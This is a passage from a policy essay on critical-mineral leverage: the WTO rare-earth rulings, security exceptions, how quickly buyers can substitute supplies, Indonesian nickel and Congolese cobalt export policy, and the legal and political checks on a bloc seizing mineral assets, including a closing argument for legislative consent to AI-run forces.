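Trade law has at least once made a great power change its policy on minerals. In March 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the WTO about China's export duties and quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China argued that the duties protected the environment and the quotas conserved an exhaustible resource, according to the American trade office's statement *U.S. Trade Representative Michael Froman Announces U.S. Victory* (2014).

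A WTO panel rejected both defences in March 2014. *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate*, an analysis for the American Society of International Law, explains why. The duties raised prices abroad but not in China, so the panel did not believe they protected health. The quotas limited foreign buyers without a matching limit on Chinese ones, and reserved material for Chinese factories. The panel accepted that China was sovereign over its resources, but required it to restrict foreign buyers and its own industry even-handedly.

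The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the result in August. USTR's *Statement by U.S. Trade Representative Michael Froman on Chinese Policies* (2015) confirms that China ended the quotas early in 2015 and the duties on 1 May. It puts the extra cost to American manufacturers at up to 300 per cent.

The WTO ruling succeeded in getting China to scrap its rare earth export quota, but this came almost five years after the quota cut of July 2010. By then the price of dysprosium oxide had fallen to $265 a kilogram from $994 in 2011, according to Associated Press' *China eases controls on rare earths after WTO complaint* (2015). China also kept its export licences. Agence France-Presse's *China scraps rare earths export quota after WTO ruling* (2015) reported American concern that these could become quotas in practice, and ten years later China did use licences to restrict exports.

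By 2025, China also had a better legal argument. WTO rules let a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in cases that include war and other emergencies in international relations. *Analysing China's 2025 Rare-Earth Export Controls* (Chen, 2025) observes that Beijing justified its controls on national security grounds, as Washington had justified its controls on chips.

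China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, but the case has not reached a panel. In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) writes that whether the controls break the main trade rules is "a surprisingly close call", as is whether the security exception would excuse them. He finds that in almost eighty years, neither members nor judges have concluded that export controls imposed for security reasons broke those rules. He suspects that governments prefer not to examine one another's security claims too closely.

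In March 2026 the United States proposed that WTO judges stop reviewing governments' claims that security justifies a trade restriction. Under the proposed text, quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), an adjudicator "would not review that invocation" and would merely note it. The International Court of Justice did review such a claim in the Nicaragua case, though under a treaty with different wording. If WTO members accepted the American proposal, a government could avoid the rare-earth ruling by citing security instead of conservation.

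Enforcement has weakened as well. The United States blocked new judges to the WTO's Appellate Body until it stopped working in December 2019, as The Jakarta Post's *EU appeals WTO ruling in Indonesia steel standoff* (2025) recounts. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal. The European Union and others have set up a substitute appeals system that covers 58 members and close to 60 per cent of world trade. China has joined it, but the United States has not.

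Even a fully working WTO can only authorise the winner of a dispute to retaliate. In 2007, in a dispute over online gambling, it allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States by up to $21m a year, but this did little to change US policy. Orvia would have no more success against a bloc that produced most of the world's output.

### How quickly buyers can escape

A bloc that sells an essential input has to be careful with customers who could buy it elsewhere. A bloc that buys minerals also has less reason to pressure Orvia when it has alternatives.

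*Critical Minerals* (2026), a July study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, gives the best recent estimates for substitution and recycling. The table adds Fishman's figure for rare-earth mines and rough figures from recent projects for other mines and refineries.

| Way out | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Use a stockpile | None, if it is already full |
| Recycle more batteries, or build grid batteries without cobalt and nickel | 2–3 years |
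| Build a refinery or magnet plant | About 2–5 years once it has permits |
| Recycle chip materials | 3–10 years |
| Open a rare-earth mine | About 9 years |
| Open a large mine, counting from discovery | Often more than 15 years |
| Replace gallium or germanium in chips | Over 10 years, if at all |

Possible replacements for gallium nitride include boron nitride, aluminium nitride and diamond, but researchers are still studying their basic properties. Silicon carbide is already on sale and handles higher voltages than gallium nitride, but it switches less efficiently, so it is a worse choice for radar. One expert told GAO that germanium had no known alternative.

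Chipmakers are making little effort to find substitutes. Experts told the office that companies spend their research money on faster and smaller chips, and that China's controls on gallium and germanium had not changed this. A company that found a good substitute would also need a fab equipped to use it. A fab can cost over $15bn, and its owner sets up the equipment for particular materials.

Recycling looks somewhat more promising. By one official American estimate, factories can lose more than half of the raw material while making a semiconductor, and much of this scrap is pure and concentrated. But in 2026 only one American company was recovering gallium, germanium and indium from scrap for new chips. Old phones and screens contain smaller amounts, bonded to other materials, and methods for extracting them are still at the pilot stage. GAO warns that new recycling plants can take a decade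 or more.

Buyers escaped China's quotas for a while after 2010. Manufacturers switched to other materials for magnets and for polishing lenses, new mines opened elsewhere, and prices collapsed. The low prices then reversed part of this progress. Molycorp, the company that had reopened the American rare-earth mine now run by MP Materials, went bankrupt in June 2015, less than two months after China removed its duties. In 2025 carmakers were short of magnets again. A dominant supplier can win customers back when its prices fall, unless their governments keep paying for alternatives.

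Still, the risk that buyers will switch to other suppliers can restrain a supplier before any of them do. Chen argues that each use of the rare-earth controls speeds up other countries' efforts to replace China as a source, so Beijing has to use them sparingly.

AI may speed up the search for substitutes, but customers of the bloc's AI models would find it hardest to end their dependence, because they cannot stockpile the models. Being able to buy elsewhere also does not protect a country from military force.

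### Indonesia's nickel and Congo's cobalt

Countries that own minerals can also refuse to sell on the buyer's terms. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020. It also required companies to process the ore domestically. On official figures, its nickel exports rose from about $3bn in 2017 to more than $30bn in 2022, because it was now selling metal and steel. The Star's *Power struggle over nickel and palm oil* (2025) describes Indonesia as a major exporter of several stainless steel products. Much of the profit goes to the smelters' Chinese owners, so the export figures overstate what Indonesians gained.

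Trade law did not stop Indonesia from restricting raw material exports. A WTO panel upheld every European claim against its export ban and processing rule, according to the European Union's *WTO panel rules against Indonesia's export limitations on raw materials*. Indonesia appealed to the defunct Appellate Body and kept the ban. In November 2025 the European Union also appealed to the defunct body after losing a case about its own duties on Indonesian steel, which Indonesia called "appalling".

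Indonesia's attempt to do the same with bauxite in 2014 was much less successful. Chinese refiners bought from Malaysia, Australia and Guinea instead, and built only a few refineries in Indonesia. American pressure has also tested the nickel policy. In July 2025, facing a 32 per cent tariff, Indonesia agreed to lift restrictions on exports of critical minerals to the United States. Its officials then said this meant processed minerals, not ore.

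Congo stopped cobalt exports in February 2025, when the price was unusually low. In October it replaced the ban with quotas, which it set at 96,600 tons a year for 2026 and 2027. It had produced about 220,000 tons in 2024. The price rose from about $21,000 a ton before the ban to over $50,000 by the end of 2025. The 2024 output would have been worth about $4.6bn at the old price, and a year's quota would be worth about $4.8bn at the new one, so the mines could earn slightly more from less than half the cobalt.

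That may not last. Cobalt is a by-product of Congo's copper, so unsold stock builds up and could depress the price later. High prices also encourage battery makers to stop using cobalt, and GAO thinks they could do so for grid storage within two or three years.

Indonesia's power seems to have come more from competition among Chinese companies and its large share of the world's nickel than from rivalry between blocs. Nearly all the smelters were Chinese, and each company feared losing ore to the others. The companies had replaced Indonesia's bauxite, but it had too much of the world's nickel for them to do the same again easily. Congo has an even larger share of the world's cobalt. Rivalry between blocs may still help explain why neither country suffered worse retaliation. Beijing had good reason to be patient with Congo in 2025, when Washington was offering Congo a partnership.

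A rival buyer raises the price an owner can get, but only if the bloc has to pay at all. In the earlier example, the deposit is worth 100 to the bloc and 20 to Orvia. If a rival offers 70, the bloc must pay at least 70. But if the bloc can seize the deposit at a cost of 5, it doesn't need to outbid anyone, and the rival's offer is useless to Orvia unless the rival will also defend the deposit. A large AI lead could leave the rival unable to offer either money or protection. Owners could still act together. Congo and Indonesia, for example, mine more than four-fifths of the world's cobalt between them, but a joint embargo would only work against a bloc unwilling to use force.

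### Who inside the bloc could refuse

Courts have stopped an American president from seizing factories. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do this without Congress, and he gave the mills back. It also struck down Trump's country-wide tariffs in 2026. In both cases, American businesses were defending their interests under American law. The owner of a refinery abroad has much less protection. The Trump administration did not seek approval from Congress before the raid on Caracas.

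Congress could do more. Ikenberry told Maben that the United States cannot formally leave NATO without an act of Congress, although a president can weaken the alliance without leaving it. He wants Congress to recover its role in tariffs and security from presidents who govern by executive order. He also thinks polarisation makes American promises less durable, because each party may undo what the other agreed to.

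Companies seldom refuse government demands. Clayton and colleagues used language models to study what executives and analysts said about government pressure, and found that Western companies had largely complied with American demands to sell less technology to China. Companies can decline to invest in conquered or unstable places, as ExxonMobil did at first in Venezuela, but another operator may take the work.

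Allies have a mixed record of restraining one another. Truman's refusal to support Britain in 1951 kept British troops out of Abadan, but there the stronger ally was restraining the weaker one. When Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil in March 2003, they invaded from Kuwait instead. Denmark had more success over Greenland because it was refusing to give up its own territory. An ally's refusal has the most effect when the bloc's leader needs something that ally has, so ASML gives the Netherlands more influence than its army does.

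A Chinese-led bloc would have fewer domestic restraints, since the Communist Party controls China's legislature and courts. Chinese companies can still evade orders, as exporters did when they smuggled rare earths to get around China's export quotas.

In either bloc, people can obstruct a government because it needs officials to carry out its orders, soldiers to occupy a refinery and engineers to run it. If AI could do those jobs, a president or party leader could ignore many more objections, including a court's, without changing any law. Countries should start requiring a legislature's consent for the use of AI-run forces abroad before their governments stop depending on people who might say no.
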